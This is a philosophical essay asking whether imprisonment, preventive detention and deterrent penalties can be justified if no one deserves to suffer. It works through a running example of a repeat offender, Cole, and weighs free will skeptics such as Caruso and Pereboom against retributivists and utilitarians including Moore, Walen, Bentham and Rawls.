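# Can Detention and Deterrence Be Justified If No One Deserves to Suffer?

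## Desert, blame and protection

Philosophers of punishment ask what entitles a state to treat offenders in ways that would plainly be wrong for anyone else, such as locking them up for ten years. A familiar answer is that offenders deserve it. Some philosophers think no offender deserves to suffer, because no one has the kind of control over their actions that desert would require. They think the state may still restrain dangerous people, and some think it may also penalise offenders to deter others. Critics doubt that anyone can reject desert and still justify these practices.

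Suppose that a man named Cole stabs a stranger outside a bar. He did much the same three years ago, he knew both times that it was wrong, and he tells the police he will probably do it again. Almost everyone would want the state to lock Cole up, but people give quite different reasons, and often several at once.

Retributivists hold that wrongdoers deserve proportionate punishment, and that this is what justifies imposing it. In *Retributivism, Free Will, and the Public Health-Quarantine Model*, Caruso quotes the legal theorist Michael Moore as a leading example. Moore grants that punishment may also deter criminals or comfort victims, but he considers such effects a "happy surplus" and no part of what makes the punishment just.

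Retributivists have basic desert in mind. In *Hard-Incompatibilist Existentialism*, Pereboom and Caruso define a person as deserving blame in this sense if he deserves it just because he did the act, understanding that it was wrong, and not because blaming him will do some good or because people would agree to a rule of blaming. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) isolates the idea with a thought experiment in which an all-knowing judge meets Cole after death, when nothing the judge does can protect anyone, reform Cole or serve as a warning. If it could still be right to treat Cole worse than a gentler man, even slightly, then Cole deserves the worse treatment in the basic sense.

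The other reasons are forward-looking. While Cole is in a cell, he cannot stab anyone outside it, which is called incapacitation. He can still stab other prisoners, and Elzein (2021), in *Deterrence and Self-Defence*, cites some evidence that dangerous people offend about as often inside prison as outside, though there are few direct studies of the question. The memory of prison may put Cole off a third attack, which is special deterrence. His sentence may put off other people who feel tempted, which is general deterrence. A good programme may also change him so that he no longer wants to hurt anyone. Usage varies a little. Pereboom (2021), in *Crime, Protection, and Compassion*, classes preventive detention as special deterrence, since it too stops the same man from offending again. Elzein keeps the two separate, which is clearer.

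Some of these reasons can apply when others do not. Suppose Cole has a stroke a week after the stabbing and will never be able to lift a knife again. Incapacitation and special deterrence are no longer reasons to punish him. The retributivist's reason is as strong as before, and so is the reason from general deterrence, because a would-be attacker who reads about the sentence will find it just as frightening.

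### Punishment and detention

Whether locking Cole up is punishment depends on why the state does it. Shaw (2024), in *Expanding The Scope of The Epistemic Argument to Cover Nonpunitive Incapacitation*, counts a measure as punishment only if it is chosen partly because it is harmful or burdensome. Unlike retribution and deterrence, incapacitation doesn't require the sentence to hurt. If Cole gladly took a harmless pill that made him safe overnight, officials who wanted only to protect the public would send him home. Retributivists would think he still deserved to suffer, and officials who wanted to deter other people would have no harm or burden to threaten them with.

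Caruso, in an exchange that Shaw reports, goes further and argues that detention harms the offender only as a side effect. He appeals to the doctrine of double effect, the principle that intended harm is much harder to justify than harm that is merely foreseen. Shaw rightly doubts that the doctrine helps. Suppose Albert pays Brian to lock Albert's rival Charlie in a comfortable building for ten years. Brian does it for the money, bears Charlie no ill will and regrets any distress. He still intends to take away ten years of Charlie's liberty, and that loss is itself a harm, whether or not suffering follows. The same is true of a judge who detains Cole solely out of concern for the public. Protective detention is therefore a severe harm that the state imposes on purpose, even though it isn't punishment, and its defenders need a better justification than the absence of ill will.

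### What free will skeptics deny

Caruso, Shaw and Pereboom, in *Free Will Skepticism in Law and Society*, use "free will skeptics" for people who take seriously the possibility that human beings lack the control in action that basic desert requires. Skeptics who conclude that we do lack this control deny only that Cole deserves blame or punishment merely because he knowingly stabbed someone.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* separates moral from causal responsibility, and skeptics have no reason to doubt that Cole caused the wound. What he did was also bad. Pereboom and Caruso give the example of a serial killer who has a degenerative brain disease. We might not blame him, but we would still judge his killings morally bad. Pereboom and Caruso are more cautious about "ought". If determinism is true, earlier events and the laws of nature make every event inevitable,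 so perhaps Cole could not have held back. If "ought" also implies "can", perhaps it is false that he ought to have held back, or that he acted wrongly. They think a skeptic can resist this argument at various points, but they add that judgments of good and bad would still hold if it succeeded, and are arguably enough for moral practice. This leaves open whether skeptics can call a man like Cole an unjust aggressor, as defenders of detention often do, because the term seems to mean more than a source of bad events.

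These skeptics also accept that decisions cause actions, so Cole's deliberation makes a difference to what he does. Some scientists have argued from brain recordings that conscious intentions come too late to cause actions. In Benjamin Libet's experiments, a build-up of electrical activity in the brain came 350 to 400 milliseconds before the conscious intention to move. Pereboom and Caruso reject the argument, partly because the build-up may be only an urge or a preparation. They think Cole may well be reasons-responsive, meaning that he can recognise reasons, including threats and moral reasons, and act on them. Deterrence would be hopeless without this ability. It also makes sense to ask him why he did it, or to demand an apology, because such demands can protect people and help him to change, and they don't presuppose that he deserves to suffer.

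### Manipulation and luck

Few skeptics now rest their case on determinism, which the standard reading of quantum mechanics has thrown into doubt. Pereboom does suppose it is true when he argues against compatibilists, who think that people could have free will even if determinism were true. In his example, a team of neuroscientists programs a man, Plum, at the beginning of his life so that his reasoning is often egoistic. They intend that in his present circumstances he will deliberate and decide to kill someone, White, and he does. Plum has no irresistible desire to kill, he has a general ability to regulate his conduct by moral reasons, and he meets the other conditions that leading compatibilists set for responsibility. Many people nonetheless find it very hard to believe that he deserves to suffer for the murder. Pereboom then changes the case in stages until Plum has been shaped by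 ordinary natural causes, and challenges compatibilists to identify the stage at which Plum comes to deserve to suffer. If there isn't one, an ordinary murderer in a deterministic world is no more deserving than the Plum whom neuroscientists programmed.

Some compatibilists accept that the cases are alike and hold Plum responsible in all of them. Others look for a difference, and the most obvious one is that ordinary killers have no manipulators. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Pereboom's supporters can rewrite the story to remove such differences, and newer versions have no manipulators. Holding Plum responsible in every case is at least consistent. It goes against a strong intuition, but so does the claim that no murderer has ever deserved anything, and it isn't obvious which intuition we should reject.

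Neil Levy's argument from luck works whether or not determinism is true. Constitutive luck shapes a person's character, and so part of what he does, through genes, parents and surroundings that he did not, in the end, choose. Present luck affects him around the time of the act, through his mood, what comes to mind and whether his attention wanders. Suppose Cole's father beat him and he grew up with a violent temper. He stabbed someone on a night when he was short of sleep and the friend who usually calms him down had gone home early. With a different childhood, or perhaps just a better evening, he would have walked away. A compatibilist may reply that Cole had years to work on his temper. Levy's answer, which Caruso quotes, is that "we cannot undo the effects of luck with more luck". How hard Cole worked on his temper depended on the character he already had, or on further accidents.

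Pereboom cites some evidence of how far such luck reaches, from a study of 442 New Zealand men by Avshalom Caspi's team. The study examined a low-activity variant of MAOA, a gene that affects brain chemistry. Men with both the variant and a history of childhood maltreatment were 12 percent of the male birth cohort but accounted for 44 percent of its violent convictions. Among severely abused men with the variant, 85 percent developed some form of antisocial behaviour, but that percentage rests on very few people, since the study included only 33 severely abused men, with or without the variant. Levy's argument depends on the premise that luck of either kind cancels desert, not on the genetics. A compatibilist who is willing to hold Plum responsible can reject that premise too.

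### Using people

General deterrence seems to make Cole a tool for improving others, since he is sentenced in order to frighten them. A retributivist could reply that Cole deserves his sentence, but that reply is unavailable if no one deserves to suffer. Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat a person merely as a means, and Kantians take this to limit what we may do even for the greater good. Much depends on what "merely" means. Kerstein (2009), in *Treating Others Merely as Means*, points out that on one reading a tennis player wrongs an opponent just by trying to beat them to win a tournament, which can't be right. Using someone is normally acceptable if they consent, as when a plumber agrees to do a job for a customer, but Cole has not agreed to be used for deterrence.

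The legal philosopher Victor Tadros, who rejects desert but defends deterrent punishment in *The Ends of Harm* (2011), relies on a version of Kant's ban on using people merely as means, which he calls the means principle. Walen, in *Wrongdoing Without Motives*, explains it with two cases in which a runaway trolley is heading for five people. In the first, a bystander can turn the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In the second, the bystander can stop it only by toppling a massive man into its path. Most people would allow turning the trolley and forbid toppling the man, though each act kills one and saves five. Under the means principle, the cases differ because the massive man's body is used to save the five, while the man on the side track plays no part in saving them. Tadros does not treat the principle as absolute, and would let someone kill one person in this way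 to save a million. He also makes an exception for forcing a person to carry out a duty he already owes, and bases his defence of general deterrence on that exception.

To answer the worry that detaining Cole for other people's safety breaks the same ban, Tadros distinguishes two ways of harming someone intentionally. Eliminative use is harming a person to remove a threat he himself poses. Manipulative use is harming him as a tool for some further benefit, such as averting a threat from somebody else. In Shaw's example, you don't use a dead branch as a tool when you snap it off because it is about to poke you in the eye, but you do if you then knock something down from a high place with it. Similarly, if Cole vanished, the people he might have stabbed would be as safe as any detention could make them, but officials who had meant to make an example of him could no longer do so.

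Shaw also argues that the difference should matter because eliminative harm falls only on the person who poses the threat and goes no further than stopping it. Once manipulative harm is allowed, anyone might be a legitimate target, including an innocent man whose punishment would prevent a riot. Elzein is less convinced that this separates detention from deterrence. Detention also sacrifices Cole's interests for the safety of others, and credible threats also keep people safe, so if self-defence can outweigh Kant's ban in one case, it may do so in the other. This is a fair objection to how much weight people put on the distinction, but it doesn't show that the distinction is mistaken. Someone can think manipulative harm is much harder to justify than eliminative harm and still think a moderate fine is justified.

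Another difficulty is whether using a person depends on what the agent intends or on what the act does. Tadros emphasises intention. Walen objects with the case of a bystander who turns the trolley away from the five because he hates the man on the side track. His motive is odious, but it is implausible that he commits a wrong as serious as toppling the massive man. Similarly, a judge might detain Cole for exactly as long as safety requires, but do so to frighten the neighbourhood. If intention decides, this judge uses Cole manipulatively, even though a judge who cared only about safety would have given him the same sentence. It seems more sensible to ask whether the sentence is longer than needed to remove Cole's own threat. Cole has a strong complaint about any extra days, but a much weaker one about the judge's state of mind.

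### Desert as a reason and desert as a limit

Arguments about Cole often treat two questions as one. The first is whether the state needs desert as its reason for acting against him. The second is whether it needs desert as a limit, so that it may not punish anyone who doesn't deserve it, or punish anyone more than they deserve, however much good that would do.

One can deny that desert is a reason to punish and still accept that it limits punishment. Caruso calls this weak retributivism. On this view, wrongdoing forfeits the offender's right not to suffer a proportionate penalty, but the reason for punishing must come from something like deterrence or incapacitation. Moderate retributivists think desert is enough to justify punishment, and strong retributivists think it creates a duty to punish. Caruso sets the weak view aside because he thinks few people hold it. Walen (2012), in a review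 of Tadros's *The Ends of Harm*, argues instead that most retributivists accept that the good punishment does is a large part of its justification, and that the forfeited right matters most to them. If Walen is right, an attack on the idea that suffering can be good in itself will leave many retributivists' views largely unaffected.

Skeptics can answer the question about reasons fairly quickly. Health authorities isolate carriers of dangerous diseases to protect other people, though the carriers have done nothing to deserve it. The question about the limit is harder. If the state may punish no one beyond what he deserves, and no one deserves to suffer at all, then the state may punish no one. A skeptic who wants deterrent penalties therefore has to reject desert as a limit. That limit may not apply to detention, because detention need not be punishment. But then skeptics need something other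 than desert to rule out holding Cole in a cell for forty years, or detaining his hot-tempered neighbour, who has never stabbed anybody.

Free will skeptics disagree about what should limit the state's use of force. In *Retributivism, free will skepticism and the public health-quarantine model*, a set of replies to critics, Caruso relies among other things on a prohibition of manipulative use and on least infringement, the rule that protection must use the least restrictive measure that works. Michael Corrado, also a skeptic, doubts that such limits would hold. He prefers a model he traces to the Enlightenment reformer Cesare Beccaria, under which the state may use force only against people who have broken laws laid down in advance, and only in proportion to the harmfulness of what they did. Corrado admits that it may never be possible to justify this model fully. Retributivists are not obviously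 better placed. Walen, who remains one, concedes that they have been "fairly lazy" about explaining why people who commit crimes deserve punishment.

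## The case that punishment must be deserved

Retributivists may have neglected the foundations of their view, but they can appeal to some powerful cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014), which Alec Walen wrote and then revised with Leora Dahan-Katz in November 2026, defines retributive justice by three principles. The first is that people who culpably commit serious wrongs morally deserve to suffer proportionate punishment. The second is that it is right, or good in itself, for a legitimate punisher to impose that punishment, whatever its other effects. The third is that no one may punish people who don't deserve it, or punish anyone out of proportion to the wrong. A state that accepted these principles would have a reason to punish Cole and a limit on how severe the punishment could be.

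The encyclopedia supports the idea with a story about a rapist who has since become too ill to commit any violent crime. He has enough money to live on, so he won't steal either. The judge could send him to a tropical island of his choice to relax all day, as long as he regularly visited the island's prison to pose for the cameras in prison clothes. The public would believe he was suffering, and the footage would deter others as effectively as a real sentence would. Nobody would ever find out. Many people think this would be unjust, although it makes no one less safe, and the obvious explanation is that he deserves to be punished.

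The story also involves a large official lie, which may explain some of the discomfort. Caruso discusses a case without such a lie, taken from a psychological study. A man has beaten someone to death, and two years in prison have almost certainly reformed him. Prosecution and defence agree that keeping him in prison longer would deter nobody else. Caruso thinks holding him longer would be unjust, while retributivists will generally think two years is too little for a killing. Many people with no theory of punishment would presumably agree with the retributivists.

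Moore, the retributivist who treats deterrence as a welcome side effect of punishment, adds an argument from guilt. If he had committed a horrible violent crime, he hopes he would feel "guilty unto death" and welcome punishment. He thinks it would be condescending to judge other offenders by a different standard. One could object that people may do things to themselves that others may not do to them, or that Moore is only guessing at how a murderer should feel. Moore would find it harder to explain why guilt isn't enough. If Cole lay awake every night hating what he had done, it isn't obvious what imprisoning him would add.

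### What desert explains

Desert also accounts for limits on punishment that almost everyone accepts. If punishment were only a way of preventing crime, it would be hard to explain why a state may not convict an innocent person whenever that would prevent more crime. Retributivists can say that he doesn't deserve punishment. They can explain excuses in the same way. Someone who takes another person's laptop, honestly and reasonably believing it is his own, doesn't deserve punishment, and neither does someone who takes it because another person has threatened to break his child's legs.

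The size of the penalty raises a similar problem. Suppose thirty-year sentences for shoplifting would deter so much theft that they did more good than harm. A pure consequentialist would then have reason to impose them, but a retributivist would not, because nobody deserves thirty years in prison for stealing a coat.

Retributivists can also answer the charge that the state uses Cole to frighten other people. If he deserves ten years, he would deserve them even if no one else ever heard about the sentence, so the state can welcome the deterrent effect without relying on it to justify the sentence. Herbert Morris went further and argued that offenders have a right to punishment. Walen argues that a culpable wrongdoer incurs a "guilt-debt" to the public, which the state may collect through fines, public service, compulsory rehabilitation or hard treatment that deters others. Cole would then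 have no more reason to complain of being used than a debtor has when a court seizes his savings. But the debt depends on his culpability, and a skeptic who attributes wrongdoing to bad luck will ask how it could create such a debt.

### Weaker kinds of retributivism

Some philosophers want these protections without claiming that it is good for wrongdoers to suffer. Katrina Sifferd defends the weak retributivism that Caruso sets aside. On this view, wrongdoers forfeit their right against punishment, but desert alone isn't enough to justify punishing them. Fischer's *Punishment and Desert* (2006) quotes David Dolinko's description of a similar position, "modest retributivism", in which the goal of punishment is deterrence or protection.

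The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that treating desert purely as a limit on punishment is contradictory. If Cole may not get more than he deserves, he must deserve some amount, and saying that he deserves it already gives a reason to impose it. Talking only about forfeited rights avoids the contradiction, but makes it less clear why a worse crime should forfeit more. The contradiction doesn't seem fatal, because Sifferd could grant that desert is a reason to punish and add that it is far too slight to justify the cost and misery of a prison. The retributivist Douglas Husak raises this possibility when he asks why so few of his colleagues want more punishment.

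Sifferd has more trouble explaining why anyone deserves punishment. She thinks being able to respond to reasons is enough, and she defends holding such people responsible on the grounds that it helps them become better moral agents. Caruso replies that penalties justified in this way are really incentives. He is right that this isn't basic desert, and the difference affects how firmly desert limits punishment. If we respect desert because doing so has good effects, it is unclear why we should keep respecting it when ignoring it would do more good.

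Mario De Caro accepts that doubts about free will are strong enough to rule out punishing people because they deserve it, but he would still keep desert as a protection. Caruso is sympathetic but thinks this is unnecessary, since he would detain competent people only if they had committed an offence, and the right of self-defence doesn't apply against people who pose no threat. De Caro's proposal makes sense for the innocent, because they deserve no punishment on any theory, so doubts about free will are no reason to stop protecting them. But Cole's case raises the usual problem that if we doubt anyone deserves to suffer, keeping desert as a limit seems to rule out punishing him at all.

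Dana Nelkin gives desert a more active part. She thinks that desert, together with something like the need to protect citizens, can give the state a reason to punish, though she doesn't think it is good in itself for wrongdoers to get what they deserve. Joel Feinberg held a related principle, that if someone must suffer, it is better, other things being equal, that the person at fault should. Suppose the state can prevent a number of stabbings only by imposing a burden on someone. It seems fairer to impose it on Cole than to impose it on a passer-by or leave it with the next victims. This is probably the most attractive way to combine desert with deterrence, because no one has to value suffering for its own sake. But Cole must still be at fault in a way that makes him deserve the burden. Nelkin believes the skeptics can be answered on that point, and accepts that if they can't, we would have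 to consider justifications without desert.

Michael McKenna accepts that some harm to wrongdoers is good in itself, but only harm of a certain kind. In *Michael McKenna's "Responsibility and Desert"* (2025), he argues that the only harmful punishments people deserve are those that help them feel guilt suited to the particular wrong they did. He compares blame and punishment to replies in a conversation that the wrongdoer began. He thinks a world in which Cole feels bad about the stabbing is better than one in which he doesn't, but that mere suffering has no such value. In *Responsibility and Desert* (2025), a review of McKenna's book, Piovarchy explains the idea by comparing guilt to grief. Grief hurts, but a life in which one felt none for the people one loved would be worse.

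This makes retributivism much easier to accept, but it also justifies much less punishment. McKenna says that American-style prisons are too crude to produce the right kind of guilt. Piovarchy doubts that you can force a point on someone who rejects it and still respect him as a partner in conversation, and wonders what would be left to say once the offender did feel guilty. If Cole were sincerely remorseful after a month, McKenna could reply that further punishment still expresses something fitting. But he would then face the same question as Moore about why guilt isn't enough. Walen thinks that punishment is badly designed for producing guilt, and that the state could not make it much better at this without failing to respect people's autonomy.

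### Punishing on a doubtful theory

Even someone who thinks that offenders probably deserve to suffer may hesitate to lock them up on that basis. Caruso turns this hesitation into an argument, usually called the epistemic argument, which Pereboom, Shaw and others have also developed:

1. Legal punishment harms people on purpose, often severely, so the case for it must meet a high standard of proof. If there is a significant chance that the case is unsound, punishing is seriously wrong, at least in the absence of some other justification.
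2. The retributive case for punishment assumes that offenders deserve to suffer in the basic sense.
3. If the grounds for that assumption don't meet the standard, retributive punishment is seriously wrong, with the same proviso.
4. The grounds fall far short of the standard, because the leading defences of free will all face powerful objections that no one has resolved.

Caruso concludes that retributive punishment is unjustified, and his argument doesn't require anyone to believe that free will is an illusion. Benjamin Vilhauer supports the high standard by comparing it with the one juries use. A jury may not convict Cole unless it is sure beyond reasonable doubt that he stabbed someone. His free will matters just as much to the retributive case for harming him, so it should have to meet the same standard of proof. Michael Corrado adds that the side with the better evidence wins a purely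 theoretical debate, but when a mistake would have practical consequences, how bad they would be on each side should determine who has to prove what, and how firmly.

The legal scholar Adam Kolber has also argued from uncertainty. *Humility, Not Doubt*, a reply to him, objects that attaching mathematical confidence levels to moral claims is a category mistake, and that Kolber misunderstands what controversy shows. The objection about numbers doesn't much weaken Caruso's argument, since juries manage without numbers too. The objection about controversy is stronger, because thoughtful people disagree about many moral questions, including how much force self-defence allows. A state that waited for them to agree would have to give up a lot of coercion that nearly everyone wants.

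A retributivist might instead appeal to Corrado's comparison of the harms on each side. If offenders do deserve punishment, letting them go is an injustice. But it is hard to believe this is as bad as imprisoning a man for ten years when he doesn't deserve it, and courts already acquit people who are probably guilty for a similar reason. So this comparison seems to be a strong argument against punishment whose only purpose is giving offenders what they deserve. It is a weaker argument against Nelkin, who can point to the people who might die if the state did nothing, although she would still risk punishing someone who doesn't deserve it.

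The same reasoning bears on protective detention. Caruso thinks his proposals needn't meet the high standard, partly because they aren't punitive. Shaw replies that the standard should depend largely on how severe the harm is. It would be odd to demand proof beyond reasonable doubt from a retributivist who wants to impose a fine, but accept much weaker proof from someone who wants to detain a man for decades. Caruso also wants the court to require proof beyond reasonable doubt that Cole committed the stabbing, which would be hard to justify if humane treatment lowered the standard.

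Shaw thinks detention can meet the standard, because the state has to prove only that the risk justifies detention, not that the offender would have struck again. We can be sure of that even when the harm is unlikely. For example, if there were a 10 percent risk that pressing a button would destroy the world, we could be sure beyond reasonable doubt that it was right to stop people from pressing it.

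This is correct, but it helps less with Cole. Keeping people away from a button barely restricts them, and everyone's life depends on it. Suppose Cole has a 30 percent chance of stabbing someone in the next ten years. Reasonable people will disagree about whether that is enough to detain him for all ten, much as they disagree about free will, and the estimate may be badly wrong. Anyone who rejects retribution because it is too doubtful should therefore be wary of long detention based on a moderate risk or an unreliable estimate. The argument doesn't rule out restraining a man who is plainly about to attack, and it may allow a shorter detention for someone with Cole's record.

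### The state's role and the desire for revenge

Even if Cole does deserve to suffer, it doesn't follow that the state may make him suffer. Dolinko imagines a father who leaves almost everything to a reprobate son and a pittance to a loving one. The loving son may well deserve half of the estate, but that doesn't entitle anybody to take it from his brother.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two answers. Antony Duff and Dahan-Katz think retribution depends on relationships, so the state must respond to Cole because of its relationship to him, not because it happens to be well placed to impose deserved suffering. Others say that deserving punishment, unlike deserving an inheritance, includes losing the right not to be punished. If true, this second answer explains why someone may punish Cole, but it assumes that wrongdoing makes him lose that right without explaining why.

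Caruso also doubts that the state can find out what people deserve. Criminal law isn't designed to consider everything that affects blameworthiness. To know what Cole deserved, a court might have to know how far his father's beatings had shaped his temper and how hard it was for him to walk away that night. Retributivists can reply that courts should lean towards leniency when they don't know. That would reduce the number of people punished more than they deserve, but the sentences would then match desert only very roughly.

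Pereboom suspects that retributive justifications may really be vengeful ones. He argues that if we can't rule this out beyond reasonable doubt, and vengeance is illegitimate, we have reason to think it immoral to base punishment on retribution. Retributivists usually reply that retribution differs from revenge. Robert Nozick pointed out that revenge is personal and involves pleasure in someone else's suffering, while retribution need involve no emotion, or only pleasure that justice has been done. Moore adds that there could be a retributive reason to punish a wrongdoer even if no one wanted revenge on him.

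These differences are real, but they concern what retribution is, while Pereboom worries about why we find it convincing. Moore himself lists emotions that might lie behind retributive judgments, including cruelty, sadism, envy and cowardice. Tribalism is also deeply rooted in human nature, and few people take that as evidence that it is right.

Shaun Nichols, who defends retribution as a basic norm, replies that an emotional source doesn't by itself discredit a norm, because other norms we don't intend to give up, such as the norm against hurting innocent people, also draw on emotion. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that emotion always corrupts moral judgment. But the two norms aren't quite equally safe to trust, because we will have locked Cole up for nothing if we are wrong to trust our anger at him, whereas wrongly trusting our sympathy for innocent people will probably make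 us too gentle.

### Whether proportionality limits anything

Retributivists often say that without desert there is no principled limit on sentences. Caruso replies that proportionality is too vague to provide one. The United States has long claimed to limit punishment to what offenders deserve, yet one in seven people in its prisons is serving a life sentence or a term longer than a natural life. An accomplice in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing received 161 life sentences. Sentences for the same crime vary widely around the world, and Caruso thinks prejudice can easily influence judgments of how grave a crime is and what penalty fits it.

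American sentencing may show only that legislatures ignore proportionality. Husak (2021), in *Retributivism and Over-Punishment*, agrees that mass incarceration is unjust but denies that retributive philosophy was a main cause of it. Caruso's charge of vagueness would remain even if Husak were right about the history. Walen discusses that charge in detail in *Challenges to the Notion of Retributive Proportionality*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplement.

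People agree surprisingly well when they rank thefts, assaults and frauds by seriousness, even when the differences are small. In one study, they consistently distinguished a thief who entered an open garage from one who broke into a locked house. Very different crimes are harder to compare. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked whether negligently causing the destruction of a city is worse than intentionally wounding a single policeman, and it is hard to know how to begin answering.

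A ranking of crimes isn't enough to set penalties in any case. A state could punish worse crimes more severely while keeping every penalty between a fine of $1 and a fine of $100, or between forty and sixty years in prison. The penalty for murder would be a $100 fine on the first scale, and the penalty for littering would be forty years in prison on the second. Walen therefore suggests that each jurisdiction should fix a few penalties within broad limits, heavy for grave wrongs and light for minor ones, and use the ranking to fill in the rest. Because punishment involves suffering, the jurisdiction should also keep the whole scale as low as its other aims allow.

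Greg Roebuck and David Wood think such a scale is still too loose. They argue that a state committed to proportionality must stop punishing altogether if it can't show that a sentence isn't excessive. Walen answers that desert sets only a range of acceptable scales, not an exact sentence that the state could exceed. That seems right, since even a vague limit can rule out many sentences, such as thirty years for shoplifting. But Cole might get four years in one country and twelve in another, and each country could say he deserved his sentence, even though desert wouldn't settle whether he should serve the extra eight years.

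Kolber raises a problem that Walen admits is difficult. If Cole spends six months in jail before his trial and then receives a one-year sentence, most people think he should serve only six more months. Yet no one meant the first six months as punishment. If they count, perhaps what matters is how much Cole suffers, whether or not anyone means it as punishment. Many retributivists deny this. If the first six months don't count, the state could hold him for years to protect other people and then make him serve his full deserved sentence.

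Caruso proposes to limit sanctions by the danger a person poses. He thinks researchers can study danger in a way they can't study desert. Evidence may well improve estimates of how likely Cole is to attack someone, but it can't settle how likely an attack must be before the state may detain him. Caruso's limit therefore involves a value judgment too.

Retributivists also rely on limits that don't come from desert. When Claire Finkelstein objected that they can't explain why torture or forced sterilisation is wrong as a punishment, Walen replied that they are free to appeal to human dignity. *The Enduring Pertinence of the Basic Principle of Retribution* goes further and argues that the restrictions that make criminal law fair exist to keep retribution in check and aren't themselves retributive. If so, skeptics could adopt many of the same restrictions. Dignity would give them a reason not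 to torture Cole, but it is less clear that it would help them decide how much longer to hold a man who stabs a stranger than one who steals a coat.

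## Justifying deterrence by its results

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, thought a legislator could work out how severely to punish a stabbing or a theft without asking what anyone deserves. Utilitarians judge laws and actions by how much they increase or reduce everyone's happiness, and the offender's happiness counts as much as the victim's. Bentham therefore starts *Cases Unmeet for Punishment*, a chapter of his 1789 book, from the claim that "all punishment in itself is evil". In his view, the state may punish Cole only to prevent something worse.

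Bentham lists four kinds of case in which the state should not punish. Punishment is groundless if the act did no harm on balance, for instance because the person affected freely consented to it. It is useless if it couldn't have prevented the act, as when the legislature passes the law only after the act. It is unprofitable if it does more harm than it prevents, and needless if something less harmful, such as education, would work as well.

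To judge whether a penalty is unprofitable, the legislator has to consider several kinds of pain. People who obey the law give up whatever they wanted to do. People who break it worry about the penalty, then suffer it if the police catch them, and their families and friends suffer too. The main benefit is preventing crime, by reforming the offender, disabling him or making an example of him. Bentham considered example the most important, because there is only one offender but many other people may be tempted. He also counted the satisfaction that victims get from seeing the offender suffer, but he thought it could never make up for that suffering, so the state should not punish anyone for that alone.

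Suppose a country raises its sentence for attacks like Cole's from three years to five. Its courts sentence twenty men a year, and the change prevents four stabbings a year. Each year's sentences then add forty years of imprisonment and the distress of twenty families, and the legislator has to judge whether preventing four stabbings justifies that suffering. If it doesn't, then as Bentham argues in *The Rationale of Punishment*, the legislator has prevented one evil by causing a greater one. If better policing of bars would prevent the same four stabbings with less suffering, the extra two years are needless. Both judgments depend on how many stabbings the longer sentence prevents, which is hard to measure.

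John Rawls (1955) points out in *Two Concepts of Rules* that the theory also yields a rough proportionality. If robbery and murder carried the same sentence, a robber would have little reason to leave a witness alive, so worse crimes should carry heavier penalties. And because every penalty is an evil, the whole scale should be as low as it can be while still deterring crime. These principles don't strictly rule out thirty years for shoplifting. W. D. Ross objects in *The Ethics of Punishment* that we would feel certain such a penalty was unjust even if nothing milder would deter people. Bentham could say only that the penalty would probably cause more misery than the offence does.

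### Threats without free will

None of this requires the kind of free will that skeptics deny, since a threat can influence anyone who responds to reasons. Bentham saw that his theory didn't depend on free will. People commonly said that the law excuses infants and the insane because they lack "the free use of their will". He replied in a note that this mattered only insofar as it meant that threats wouldn't work on them.

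H. L. A. Hart found a gap in this explanation of excuses. Bentham shows only that it is useless to threaten a man who is having a psychotic episode. Punishing him might still deter sane people, including any who hoped to get away with a crime by pretending to be insane. A retributivist can say that the man doesn't deserve punishment, but Bentham has to show that excusing him does more good than punishing him, perhaps because people would otherwise live in fear of punishment for things they couldn't help. That is plausible, but it makes the man's protection depend on how other people would react, and the same is true for people who have done nothing at all.

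### The innocent man and the mob

McCloskey (1965), in *A non-utilitarian approach to punishment*, argues that utilitarianism, consistently applied, requires punishments that most people find unjust. In his best-known case, the only way a small-town sheriff can prevent riots that would kill hundreds of people is to frame and execute an innocent man.

A utilitarian will probably say that the truth might come out and destroy people's trust in the law. But McCloskey can add that the sheriff has excellent evidence that nobody will ever find out. J. J. C. Smart, a utilitarian, admits in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* that the sheriff ought then to frame the man. McCloskey had suggested that Smart was happy with this conclusion, but Smart protests that he isn't. He hopes such a case will never arise, and he thinks we would be right to fear anyone who could frame the man. But he points out that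 the alternative is also hard to accept, since hundreds of people would die painfully.

Ross traces the problem to how utilitarians think about ordinary punishment. He says they see no difference in principle between punishing a guilty man and quarantining people for the good of the community. Bülow (2026) explains in *Ross om bestraffning* that in both cases the utilitarian asks only whether the consequences for society justify the suffering, so guilt matters only when it affects those consequences.

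Ross meant this as a criticism, but free will skeptics such as Pereboom and Caruso welcome the comparison. Accepting it doesn't commit them to settling both questions by adding up benefits. Most of us would object to quarantining a healthy man just to calm a mob that wrongly believed he was infected. Caruso's rule against restraining people who pose no threat would protect both him and the sheriff's victim.

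Ross himself held that someone who violates other people's rights loses much of his own, which leaves the state free to punish him but doesn't oblige it to. An innocent man keeps his rights. Ross allowed that punishing him might still be right if the whole nation would otherwise perish, but insisted that the state would then be overriding a separate duty of justice. This seems closer than Smart's view to what most people think about the sheriff, since it explains why framing an innocent man would wrong him even if it were justified.

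### Rawls and telishment

Rawls defends the utilitarian by separating two questions. If a boy asks his father why a certain man is in jail, the father might say that the man robbed a bank. If the boy asks why people put other people in jail at all, the father might say that it keeps everyone safe. Rawls thinks legislators should answer the general question by looking at the institution's effects, while judges should look at what the accused did. In this system, no one has the job of deciding whether to punish an innocent man for the public good.

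Anyone who thinks utilitarians must approve of framing people should therefore describe an institution that permits it. Rawls imagines one called "telishment", in which senior judges, consulting with the chief of police and others, may arrange the trial and conviction of an innocent man during a crime wave if they think it would be best for society. Abuse of this power would be very hard to prevent because the scheme depends on deceiving the public. Citizens would wonder whether each convict was guilty and whether they themselves would be next. Rawls compares penalties to prices, which can't guide shoppers if they change at random or if shoppers learn them only after agreeing to buy. Similarly, people have less reason to obey the law if the state sometimes jails those who do.

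Binder and Smith (2000), in *Framed*, add that critics cite no passage in which the founders of utilitarian penology recommended framing anyone. They argue that Bentham mainly wanted to design a government that could identify the public good, pursue it faithfully and be seen to do so. This aim rules out deceiving the public, and therefore framing the innocent.

Rawls does make it very unlikely that utilitarians should give officials a standing power to frame people. But McCloskey's sheriff has to decide what to do about one particular riot. Telling him that the rules of his office forbid framing people doesn't help unless he has a reason to follow those rules. Rawls points out that a chess player can't defend a move by saying that it serves the general good. Yet if an illegal move would somehow save hundreds of lives, the player should make it, and a utilitarian sheriff will think the same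 about breaking the law.

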